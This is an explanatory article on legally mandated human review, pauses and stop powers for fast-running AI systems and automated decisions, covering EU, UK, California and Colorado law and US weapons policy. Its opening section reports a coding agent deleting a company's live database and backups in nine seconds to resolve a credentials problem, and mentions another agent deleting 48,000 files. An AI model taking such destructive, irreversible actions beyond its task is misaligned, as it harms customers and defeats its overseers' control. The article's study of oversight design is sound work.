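# Legally Required Human Review and Pauses in AI Systems That Run at Machine Speed

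## What is a mandated human review window or pause?

A mandated human review window or pause is a legal requirement that an automated system wait for a person, or allow a person to intervene, at a defined point in its work. Legislators have taken up such requirements because a growing share of software operates at machine speed, too fast for a person to follow and respond to each step. Many of the newest proposals concern AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little or no direction along the way. The requirements go by several names ("human oversight", "human in the loop", "kill switch"), and two rules with the same name can give a person very different things to do.

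An AI agent might maintain the live database of a company that sells booking software to car rental firms, adding records, correcting them and clearing out old storage 300 times an hour. A person could intervene at four points. The agent could submit a change and wait for approval before making it. The database could accept the change but hold it for a day or two to give someone time to cancel it. Software could count deletions and freeze the agent when the count passes a limit. Or a person could read the log the next morning, restore the missing records and narrow the agent's permissions.

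Something close to this happened on April 24, 2026 to PocketOS, a company that makes such software. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds with a single call to the cloud host Railway. The agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into a credentials problem and chose deletion as the fix. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, complained in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* that the deletion required no confirmation. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explained for Railway that customers who deleted the same storage through the company's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API, the interface that other programs use, took effect immediately. Railway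 recovered the data and extended the 48-hour hold to the API.

### Five forms of intervention

An approval gate holds an action until a person approves it. For example, AGORA's *California SB 833* (2025), an unenacted bill, would require a person to watch any AI system that a state agency uses to run critical infrastructure, and to approve each plan or action before the system executes it.

A review window is a fixed period during which a decision is on hold, or can still be reversed, so that a person can examine it. Railway's 48-hour window is an example.

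A triggered pause is an automatic halt that begins when a measurement crosses a preset limit, such as fifty deletions in a minute. It suits systems that run at machine speed because nobody has to notice a problem first. But a limit on the number of deletions would not have protected PocketOS, where a single call caused all the damage.

A waiting period is a fixed time between the completion of an AI model and a specified use of it, such as public release. It usually applies to frontier models, which are those at or near the highest capability yet reached. The FDA, the US drug regulator, has a similar rule. Under its *IND Application Procedures*, an application to test a new drug on people can go into effect 30 days after the agency receives it, unless the agency imposes a hold.

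Stop power is the legal authority and technical ability to halt a running system. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog, *Perez on the Law of Stop* (2026), the legal scholar Oren Perez argues that a red button provides only the technical part. Many actors share control over an AI agent, and halting it in one place may not halt what it has started elsewhere. A California proposal from late 2026, described in Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, addresses the legal part by letting the state order a company to disable a dangerous model. The order would stay in force while courts heard the company's appeal.

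| Form | Who acts | What starts it | How long it lasts | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | A reviewer | The system proposes an action | Until the reviewer answers or a deadline passes | The action stays blocked, unless a deadline rule lets it through |
| Review window | A reviewer who sees a reason to object | The system makes a decision | A fixed time, often hours or days | Usually the decision takes effect or becomes final |
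| Triggered pause | Software halts the system; a person or a clock restarts it | A measurement crosses a limit | A set time, or until someone restarts the system | The system restarts or stays halted, depending on the rule |
| Waiting period | The developer holds the model back while reviewers examine it | The developer completes a model | A fixed time | Usually the planned use goes ahead |
| Stop power | An official or operator with the authority | A judgment that the running system is dangerous | Until the holder of the power, or a court, lifts the stop | The system keeps running |

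### The default on silence

A rule's effect depends heavily on what happens when the reviewer doesn't respond, which the last column shows. Suppose one reviewer can read one database change a minute. The agent makes 300 an hour, so 240 go unread. If unread changes proceed by default, those 240 take effect when the hold runs out, and the rule has only delayed them. If they stay halted, the backlog grows by 240 an hour. By the end of an eight-hour shift it holds 1,920 changes, or 32 hours of reading, and the reviewer is under heavy pressure to approve faster.

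Software makers treat this choice as a setting. In Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, a worked example for developers, the agent can wait for hours, days or indefinitely, and it cancels the action if the person refuses or the time runs out. Agno's *Timeout* describes a deadline after which the software settles the open request under a policy the developer chose. The industrial agents in HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight* work in a similar way. So two companies could install what looks like the same approval gate and get opposite results when the reviewer doesn't respond in time. A statute that requires "human approval" without specifying what happens when time runs out may permit both.

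Neither default is safe in every case. Staying halted does little harm when the blocked action is a deletion, but data could be lost when it is a repair to a failing database. SB 833 made an exception for this problem. If the staff in charge of oversight found prior approval "substantially disruptive", the agency would instead review the system's actions periodically, after they happened. Approving every action disrupts fast systems most, so the exception would probably have freed systems that run at machine speed from the need for prior approval.

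### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and lawyers usually describe a person's role in an automated decision as "in the loop" or "on the loop", but they use both phrases loosely. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define them with a causal test, which asks what would happen without the person. If the system would produce no decision, the person is in the loop. If it would still produce one, but the person could prevent, change or override it, the person is on the loop. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

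An older, influential scale of automation levels places a computer that acts if a person approves at level 5, and one that gives the person limited time to veto at level 6. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between these adjacent levels. The difference is again what happens when the person doesn't respond. A person is in the loop if an approval gate stays shut without a response, and on the loop if a review window lets unopposed decisions through. By the same reasoning, an approval gate that approves automatically after a timeout is an on-the-loop arrangement, even if the vendor calls it something else.

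People on the loop can also act at different times. The database agent's supervisor might watch a dashboard and step in at once, read the logs every week and adjust the agent's future behavior, or set its permissions before it starts. Baum and Laux call these modes synchronous, asynchronous and anticipatory. A mode is synchronous if the person can act before the output takes effect, however long the wait, so a two-day hold before a deletion counts. Their example of the anticipatory mode is a car's emergency brake, which works too fast for anyone to correct, though a person can adjust the distance at which it triggers. A triggered pause is also anticipatory, since someone chose the limit in advance. Baum and Laux suggest that this mode may remain workable for fast AI agents where the other two fail.

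Someone who must click "approve" on every change is in the loop by definition, because nothing happens without the click, but Baum and Laux deny that the click makes that person an overseer. An overseer needs systematic preparation and must be in a real position to monitor the system, intervene and substantially reduce the risk, and a click without independent judgment is only nominal review. An approval gate at PocketOS, for example, might not have prevented the deletion. The command that Railway published consists of an instruction to delete a storage volume and a string identifying it, and nothing in it marks the volume as live customer data. A reviewer who saw only that command and had twelve seconds to decide could have approved it in good faith, even without automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against other evidence.

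*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of what the reviewer would have to achieve. The group behind it, which included Baum and Laux, met in the summer of 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German center for computer science seminars. They wrote partly in response to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Their working definition describes human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task to a sufficient degree. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

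Gaube and colleagues then list what monitoring and intervention require. For monitoring, the relevant information must be available, and people must notice it and interpret it correctly. For intervention, people need the authority and skill to act, and some action that would work in the situation. The imagined PocketOS gate fails the first of these conditions. The word "sufficient" is a weak point in the definition, though, and Baum and Laux concede that no ground truth exists for "safe enough". A regulator can also check that someone clicked much more easily than that the click prevented anything.

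### Speed, volume and reversibility

Speed and volume are two of the three properties of a system that largely determine which form of intervention can work. Speed is the time between a decision and its effect, compared with the time a person needs to understand the decision. Volume is the number of decisions each reviewer faces. The two often occur together. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, for example, describes an alleged incident in which Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code deleted about 466 files a second. They still need different remedies. Holding an action addresses speed, because the reviewer has until the hold ends to understand the decision, but it doesn't reduce volume. At one file a second, a reviewer would have needed more than thirteen hours to look through those 48,000 deletions, and only more reviewers or fewer items would shorten that.

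Reversibility is whether anyone can undo an action, how long they have to do so, and how much effort or money that takes. It depends on the surrounding system as much as on the action itself. At Railway, a deletion could be undone if it was made from the dashboard, but the same deletion took effect immediately if it was made through the API. It can also be hard to tell whether an action is reversible. Crane at first believed that three months of reservations were permanently lost, but Abdelwahab explained that the backups still existed and the deletion had made them look unavailable. Undoing an action may not repair all the harm it caused. While the data was missing, some rental firms could not find records for people who had come to collect their cars.

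If few actions are irreversible, a rule can require approval beforehand only for those and let the rest be reviewed later. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that 0.8% of 998,481 sampled actions by agents built on the company's models appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent making 300 changes an hour would make two or three irreversible ones, few enough for one person to examine properly. The rate may be different for database work, and a person or system still has to identify which actions are irreversible. Claude did this in Anthropic's study by judging each action from its immediate context, but the context badly misled the agent at PocketOS.

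### Whether law should require it

Supporters of a mandate point to what companies do without one. Railway had a review window on the screen that people use but none on the interface that agents use until a customer lost a database. The drivers waiting for their cars had no say in that design. Perez's study suggests that the gap is general. Two language models coded 1,213 incidents of AI harm under a protocol fixed in advance and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. In four out of five cases without a usable stop, the missing element was legal or institutional rather than technical. If that is right, engineers could often have supplied a stop, but nobody had given them the duty or the authority. Supporters also argue from principle. "AI must remain a tool controlled by humans," California state senator Jerry McNerney said in ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'*, when his 2026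 law was signed. It requires human oversight when employers use automated systems to fire or discipline workers.

Opponents reply that a mandate tends to make people click "approve" without exercising judgment. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, because they had moved from approving actions to watching the agent work. Anthropic concludes that a duty to approve every action would add friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company sells agents and has an interest in light rules, and its evidence comes mostly from programmers, whose work is unusually easy to test. But Gaube and colleagues, who have no product to sell, also worry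 that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control and leave overseers to take the blame for harm they had no means to prevent. The objection applies most strongly to approval gates. Anthropic wants policymakers to ask whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene effectively, and a review window or a stop power could meet that standard without anyone having to approve 300 changes an hour.

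## What must a reviewer do under laws on automated decisions about people?

Lawmakers have required human review longest for software's decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or an operation. A reviewer has more opportunity to intervene in these decisions than in the deletion of a database, because each concerns an identifiable person who can object and the harm usually builds over days or weeks.

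*The right to human decision*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, examines the main forms that a legal requirement for human decisions can take. People may have a right to contest an AI's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out and have a person decide instead, or a guarantee that machines play no part in certain kinds of decision. The African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, the US and Uruguay have endorsed some right to a human decision, with little public attention. The paper argues that governments must deal with several practical problems before they implement it. One is that the line between a human decision and an AI decision is often unclear, and will become less clear as people and software make decisions together. Legislators in Europe and the US have already faced this problem and have drawn the line in quite different places.

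### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, present their side and contest the decision.

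Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a lender could pay a clerk to press a button and claim that the article doesn't apply. Europe's data protection authorities tried to close this gap with joint guidelines, which they revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

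The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a loan, and the applicant asked SCHUFA for the information behind the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice held that, where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself the automated decision. It reasoned that otherwise nobody would owe the applicant an explanation, because SCHUFA would have decided nothing and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. So a score can count as an automated decision even when a person at the lender makes the final choice. The judgment leaves open how strong the reliance must be. A lender that follows the score 97%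 of the time probably relies on it strongly enough, but it is hard to say whether one that follows it 60% of the time does.

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new Articles 22A to 22D define a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", which puts the idea behind the European guidelines into statute. The Act also loosens the old rule by letting companies leave significant decisions to software in most cases, but not when the decisions draw on sensitive data such as health records. Companies that do so must inform people and let them obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act gives little detail on what "meaningful" requires. Companies must consider how far profiling produced the decision, and a minister can specify by regulation what counts. In AI guidance that predates the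 Act, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, expected reviewers to weigh the system's recommendation against other factors and to have the authority and competence to go against it.

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which take effect on January 1, 2027, apply only where software substantially replaces human decision-making, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). A business falls outside them if its reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Many smaller businesses are not covered in any case, because the underlying privacy law applies only above roughly $28 million in annual revenue or certain volumes of personal data.

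Colorado set a much lower threshold. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, enacted in May 2026, covers software whose output people use to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about someone's job, housing, credit, insurance, health care, education or essential public services. The output must "materially influence" the decision, meaning that it affects the outcome and is more than a de minimis (negligible) factor. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) concludes that the statute does not categorically exempt decisions that a person reviews.

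In the EU, the UK and California, a company can avoid the duties by adding a qualifying reviewer, so it has an incentive to describe whatever its staff do as review. Colorado's law removes much of that incentive, because a decision is still covered if the reviewer relies on the score. But the law also covers many decisions made mostly by a manager with a little help from software.

### Before the decision or after it

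California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, comes closest to excluding machines from a decision. Health insurers may use AI when they assess whether a treatment is medically necessary, but the software may not deny, delay or modify care on that ground. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, can find a treatment unnecessary, and a refusal on that ground is invalid without such a person's decision. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

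Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 947, Senator Jerry McNerney's law on firing and discipline, on September 30, 2026. According to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from McNerney's office, employers may not rely solely on an automated system for either decision. The required oversight includes verification when such a system assists, and employers must tell the worker that they used one. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) describes a narrower trigger, with the review, notice and data-access duties applying when an employer "primarily" relies on the system. The difference matters when a score is one of several things a manager considers, as is common. Under the "primarily" standard, an employer can argue that the manager's own impression counted for more than the score, and the worker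 will find that hard to disprove.

Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, in October 2025. It covered hiring and promotion as well as discipline and dismissal, and Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* describes notices that would have gone to applicants as well as workers. In his veto message, which HR Dive reported, Newsom shared the concern about unregulated AI decisions but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that use "even the most innocuous tools" and said the bill failed to address misuse directly. The 2026 law concentrates on discipline and dismissal, where the harm is greatest and decisions are fewest. A firm might reject hundreds of applicants for each worker it fires, so leaving out hiring greatly reduces the review the law requires.

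Under Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, when a remote biometric identification system matches a face or other physical trait to a name, nobody may act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work where legislators consider it disproportionate. Those are some of the main settings in which officials would use such a system, so the exception could greatly narrow the rule.

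Most other laws let the decision take effect and offer review afterward. The GDPR's and the UK's rights to human intervention work this way, as does Colorado's right to "meaningful human review". California's privacy regulations let businesses either allow people to opt out of the automated process in advance or offer an appeal to a person with authority to overturn the result. Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for hiring and admissions software that only assesses ability to perform, if it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

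Reviewing decisions only on request takes far less time than checking every decision in advance. Suppose an insurer's software makes 10,000 adverse decisions a year and 3% of the people affected complain. If each review takes half an hour, the complaints take 150 hours and checking every decision would take 5,000. But under review on request, nobody checks the other 9,700 decisions, and the people who don't complain may be those with the least time, money or English. A reviewer who sees only complaints also learns little about errors that the people affected don't notice.

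### What the reviewer must know and be free to do

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the company that builds a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or similar procedure. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which statutes rarely name. Article 26 requires the organization that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But Article 14 concerns what overseers are able to do, not what they actually do, so a company could satisfy much of it with a well-designed screen and a reviewer who almost always agrees with the system.

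The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026 to the systems listed in Annex III, which include software for hiring, evaluating and dismissing workers. An amending regulation of July 2026 postponed them. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) reports that they will now apply from December 2, 2027 to Annex III systems and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The amendment did not change Article 22 of the GDPR, so that article remains the main EU-wide protection for workers scored by software. The European Commission had proposed rewriting Article 22 in a separate package in November 2025. The proposed text set out when solely automated decisions are allowed and clarified that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it instead.

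Colorado's statute comes closer to regulating the reviewer's conduct. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and consider the relevant primary evidence that is available. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's intended use and limitations, the categories of data behind it and the main factors that produced it. The reviewer must not "default to the system output". That last condition is aimed at nominal review, but it describes a state of mind. If someone agrees with an accurate system 98 times out of 100, the approvals don't show whether they thought hard each time or not at all.

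The state's attorney general worked on turning these conditions into rules during the second half of 2026. The first version, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), appeared in August. It called for a reviewer who, "whenever feasible", had not made the original decision and did not report to the person who had. It also barred senior managers from steering the reviewer or retaliating. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) describes the October revision, which also allowed outside reviewers if their contract prevented the company from influencing individual rulings. The revision barred automated decision-making software from performing the review, but allowed simpler tools to summarize or organize the file.

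The August draft also shows that the errors a review can catch depend on what the reviewer checks. In one example, a landlord's software recommends against renewing a lease because of past rental violations, but investigators had cleared the tenant of some of them. The software never had that information, so rerunning it would not help, and the reviewer must read the tenant's evidence. In another, a store's software refuses a shopper a credit card. The reviewer confirms that the software worked as designed and that the shopper's credit score was below the cutoff, and can stop there. This second review would catch a malfunction but not a cutoff that made no sense for the shopper, which may be what the shopper wanted a person to consider.

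### Time and proof

Nearly all of these laws limit how long a person waits for an answer, but almost none protects the time a reviewer spends on each case. A company can therefore meet the deadline even if its reviewer spends only ninety seconds on a file. Companies normally have one month to respond to a GDPR request and can extend that by two more months. California health insurers generally have five business days to decide on a planned treatment, or 72 hours if the patient faces an imminent and serious threat to health. Colorado allows 45 days for a human review.

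Colorado's final rules, which the Department of Law adopted on November 19, 2026, address the reviewer's time through the burden of proof. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the central provision, Rule 6.2. If software produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews that output before or during the decision, the state presumes that the output materially influenced the decision. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) adds that an output can count as a material influence if it filters the information the decision-maker sees or decides the matter without meaningful human involvement.

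The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. According to Staney, this includes evidence that the person independently analyzed substantial information other than the output, and had the expertise, authority and "the time reasonably necessary" to do so. Evidence that the employer went against the output also helps. In the rules' example, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption still applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that review. A manager who simply hires the top-ranked candidate cannot rebut it. Staney notes that recruiters bought these tools to get through candidates faster, and that Colorado now treats that speed as evidence against them.

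The rebuttal fits the statute imperfectly. "De minimis" seems to require that the score made no difference, but evidence of independent work shows only that a manager examined the candidates. A manager might spend an hour on each of two finalists, find them equal and pick the one with the higher score. The August proposal, in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), stated that a factor doesn't become de minimis just because other factors mattered more. On that reading, the tiebreaking score is material however diligent the manager was. An employer could also easily game the credit for disagreement by asking its managers to override the software occasionally in cases that matter little.

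Business groups object that the presumption is too broad. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the October draft went beyond the statute and should narrow the presumption to match it. The Chamber also asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules and complained that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs. The complaint about cost is reasonable, since the rules effectively require employers to record how managers reach decisions, which few do now. But without some presumption, a rejected applicant or the attorney general would have to prove how a manager reached a decision when only the employer holds the evidence.

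When someone requests a review after an adverse decision, Colorado's statute requires one only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A company that refuses on this ground must support its refusal with specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The relevant factors include the harm to the consumer, the cost and technical feasibility of the review, and whether qualified reviewers are available. The EU's GDPR imposes a similar but more general burden, because it makes companies responsible for demonstrating that they comply with its principles.

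| Law | When a person must act | What the reviewer needs | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | After the decision, on request | Authority and competence to change the decision, under the regulators' guidelines | Data protection authorities; individuals can also sue |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | While the system is in use; before any action on a biometric match | Competence, training, authority and support | National authorities, from December 2027 for most high-risk systems |
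| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | After the decision, on request | Involvement that is "meaningful" | The data protection regulator; individuals can also sue |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | After an adverse decision, on request | Training, authority, primary evidence and an understanding of the output | The attorney general only |
| California SB 947 | Before a dismissal or disciplinary decision | The means to verify the system's output | The labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors |
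| California privacy regulations | In place of the software after an opt-out, or on appeal | Authority to overturn the decision on appeal | The state privacy agency and the attorney general |
| California SB 1120 | Before an insurer refuses care as unnecessary | A clinical license and competence in the specific issue | State health insurance regulators |

### One dismissal under three laws

Suppose a warehouse company uses software to score its workers every Monday on speed and accuracy. This week, 25 of them fall below the cutoff of 40 points. A manager has an hour to review the list, or 2.4 minutes per worker, and sees only each worker's score and a chart of items packed. One worker has 38 points. A conveyor belt broke down last Thursday, and the software recorded the forty minutes she spent waiting as idle time. The maintenance log would explain this, but the manager doesn't open it and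 approves her dismissal.

In an EU country, she would first argue that the decision was solely automated. The manager had the authority to keep her on but considered only the software's output, so under the regulators' guidelines the approval looks like a token gesture. If an outside vendor calculated the score, she could also argue under SCHUFA that the vendor's scoring was itself the decision. The company would then need one of the three exceptions. Consent is a weak basis, because European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer, and the company would struggle to show that the contract made it necessary to dismiss her by software. Without an exception, the dismissal breaches Article 22, and she can complain to the regulator or sue for compensation. If the contract exception does apply, she can demand that a person look at the case again and can point to the conveyor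 belt herself. But if the manager had spent ten minutes on her file and opened the log, Article 22 might not have applied, even if the manager had then misread the log.

California's SB 947 would apply before she lost the job. The company may not rely solely on the software, and it arguably did so if the manager looked only at a score and a chart from the same system. Even if the manager's glance means the company did not rely solely on the software, it still relied primarily on it and had to verify the result. Seriously checking the forty idle minutes would probably have led to the maintenance log. The company must also tell her that it used the system, and access to her data could reveal the error. But she cannot sue under the bill itself, so she depends on the labor commissioner or a prosecutor to take up her case.

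In Colorado the dismissal could take effect the same day. If the company fired her on January 4, 2027, it would have to disclose the software's role by February 3. The state would presume that the score mattered, and with 2.4 minutes and no other evidence the company could hardly rebut that. If she requested a human review on February 3, the company would have to acknowledge the request within ten days and finish the review by March 20. By then she might have been out of work for 75 days. The August draft told companies to suspend an adverse outcome during the review "where possible", which would matter more to her than any of the deadlines. The reviewer would have to consider the maintenance log and could not use AI to help. Reading one log takes so little effort that the company could hardly call it commercially unreasonable. She could not demand a correction of the score, because the statute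 exempts scores and predictions, but she could have the forty minutes corrected because they are a factual record.

She might still have no remedy if the company ignored all of this. Colorado's law gives her no new right to sue, and Staney notes that companies have 60 days to cure a violation. A court order also limits enforcement by the attorney general for now. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, is challenging the law in federal court, and the US Department of Justice has intervened in the case. The order, which the parties agreed to and the court entered on April 27, 2026, lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. According to Legal 500, the attorney general may not investigate or prosecute violations that occur in that period. So the attorney general might be unable to act on a violation in January even if Colorado later wins. Moore & Van Allen's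 *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) notes that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to file its request, which runs to December 17, and that it might not file at all.

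## Where must a person approve before a machine acts in infrastructure or war?

Lawmakers have a stronger reason to require human approval beforehand for infrastructure and weapons than for employment decisions, because a worker wrongly dismissed by software can get her job back, but nobody can undo a gas explosion or a missile launch. The person approving the action may also have less time to decide. Protective equipment has to cut off a power fault in a fraction of a second, and a ballistic missile can arrive within minutes.

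### California's gate for state infrastructure

California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 833 in February 2025. According to CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025), the bill began as a declaration of intent to stop AI from making or executing any plan on critical infrastructure. Later versions let AI make plans but required a person to monitor it and give prior approval. These requirements applied to state agencies that run or control access to assets such as dams, highways and emergency services.

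The bill's exception let an agency's own oversight staff switch to periodic review if they found prior approval "substantially disruptive". The bill did not define disruption or set an interval for the reviews, and no outside body had to agree. An agency needed only one trained employee on its oversight staff, so one person could make the finding. Real-time monitoring would have continued, but the bill gave the monitor no express power to halt anything.

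An earlier draft, which GovBuddy's *SB 833* (2025) preserves as struck-out text, had a narrower exception. It covered only existing systems critical to state infrastructure, and only if oversight "would cause an immediate pause that would destabilize that system". Agencies could not have used it for new software, but systems that qualified would have been exempt from monitoring as well as approval.

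The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025) lists a state use of AI that illustrates how the final exception might have worked. Caltrans, the transportation department, has pilot corridors where software retimes traffic signals from live data. If the software adjusts a signal every two minutes, waiting for approval defeats its purpose, and Caltrans could fairly call that disruptive. It would struggle to say the same of an AI-drafted plan to close a bridge for repairs, which engineers would discuss for weeks anyway. So the approval requirement would have applied mostly to decisions people were already making.

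The committee defended the exception as flexibility that agencies needed, but its own analysis cites a survey that casts doubt on this. The state's Department of Technology asked 204 public bodies whether they used high-risk automated decision systems, and all 198 that replied said no. The committee found this hard to reconcile with the agencies' broad and growing use of AI. The survey covered decisions about people rather than infrastructure such as dams, but it suggests that agencies will classify their systems in whatever way gives them the fewest duties.

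Hardly anyone opposed the human approval requirement itself. TechNet, a technology industry group, led the opposition, but its published objections concerned a separate duty to report AI incidents, which McNerney removed. LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025) records a Senate vote of 37 to 0 and an Assembly committee vote of 15 to 0. The obstacle was cost, which the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 833* (2025) put at possibly tens of millions of dollars a year across all agencies. The Office of Emergency Services expected to spend $4.6 million in the first year and $2.6 million a year after that, for six positions plus training and software. The state's firefighting agency said that people already oversaw its AI tools, but it could not estimate the cost of that oversight.

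On August 20, 2025, the committee moved the bill to its suspense file, where it puts expensive bills to decide on later, and nine days later it postponed the hearing. The committee took the bill up again on August 13, 2026, and held it in committee, which in practice ended the bill's chances for the session.

### Power lines and gas valves

McNerney's second attempt, SB 1011, came in February 2026 and covered electricity and gas utilities. It limited the approval requirement to "high-risk" systems, a long list that included software that switches circuits, isolates faults, adjusts gas flow, ranks leaks by danger or updates the maps that engineers rely on. A person had to approve every output of such a system, and a licensed engineer had to approve anything that amounted to an engineering decision. The software could not carry out an action or change a record by itself. Before using a system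 in live operations, a utility also had to run it in a "staging mode" for 18 months, or another period set by regulators, while people audited and approved every change.

The Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *SB 1011* (2026) pointed out that these rules would cover equipment without AI that utilities have relied on for years. One example is a recloser, a switch that cuts the current when it detects a fault on a power line, then restores it if the fault was temporary. Other devices shut a gas line when sensors detect an earthquake. If these actions needed a person's approval, gas would keep flowing through a broken pipe until someone in a control room gave it. The committee also noted that the bill did not specify whether equipment already in service had to go through the 18 months of staging.

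SB 833 had avoided this problem through its exception. SB 1011 had no comparable exception, so legislators had to rewrite the rule itself. In April 2026 they replaced the gate with an instruction to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates private utilities, to write standards by January 1, 2028. They also replaced the staging mode with criteria for reviewers, which the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1011* (2026) sets out. Reviewers needed relevant expertise, enough time and information to evaluate the output, and authority to reject it without suffering for it. Utilities could not set performance targets or workflows that made rejection "functionally impractical", and they had to employ enough reviewers to keep the review from becoming nominal.

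These criteria described the difference between real and nominal review much better than anything in SB 833. In May, less than a month after they were added, the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1011* (2026) removed them to give the commission more flexibility and lower the state's costs, which it still estimated in the high hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. The commission would instead have had to require human review for uses that were high-risk, safety-sensitive or had a "material operational impact", and to decide for itself what staffing made the review meaningful.

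According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1011* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce still objected that the bill's definition of an AI model was broad enough to cover decades of standard utility technology, such as outage management systems. The definition probably doesn't cover a simple recloser, which follows a fixed rule and infers nothing, but it could plausibly cover newer control software. The same analysis suggests that the commission might have to decide case by case how much review each use needed. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026), McNerney had the bill moved to the inactive file on May 28, 2026, and the session ended in August without a full Senate vote.

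SB 1011 drew votes against it in all three committees that considered it, whereas SB 833 had drawn none. This is surely partly because SB 1011 put costs on private companies and city-owned utilities. But SB 833 may also have been easy to support because any agency that found its requirement inconvenient could have opted out.

### Judgment over the use of force

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 version requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to let the people in charge exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

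The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on these weapons, the US government said that "appropriate" was a flexible term and that human judgment did not require manual control. That judgment could consist of decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A commander who switches on a ship's defensive gun and limits the area it covers may therefore have exercised enough judgment for everything it then fires at. This is anticipatory oversight in Baum and Laux's terms, because the person acts before the system starts.

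The directive does require earlier approval of the weapon itself, rather than of each shot. Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. But the directive exempts several categories, including operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which leave too few seconds for a decision or present too many targets at once. The exemption therefore covers the conditions under which a reviewer is least able to keep up. Unlike SB 833's exception, it is limited to local defense against objects such as missiles, not against people, and requires an operator to supervise.

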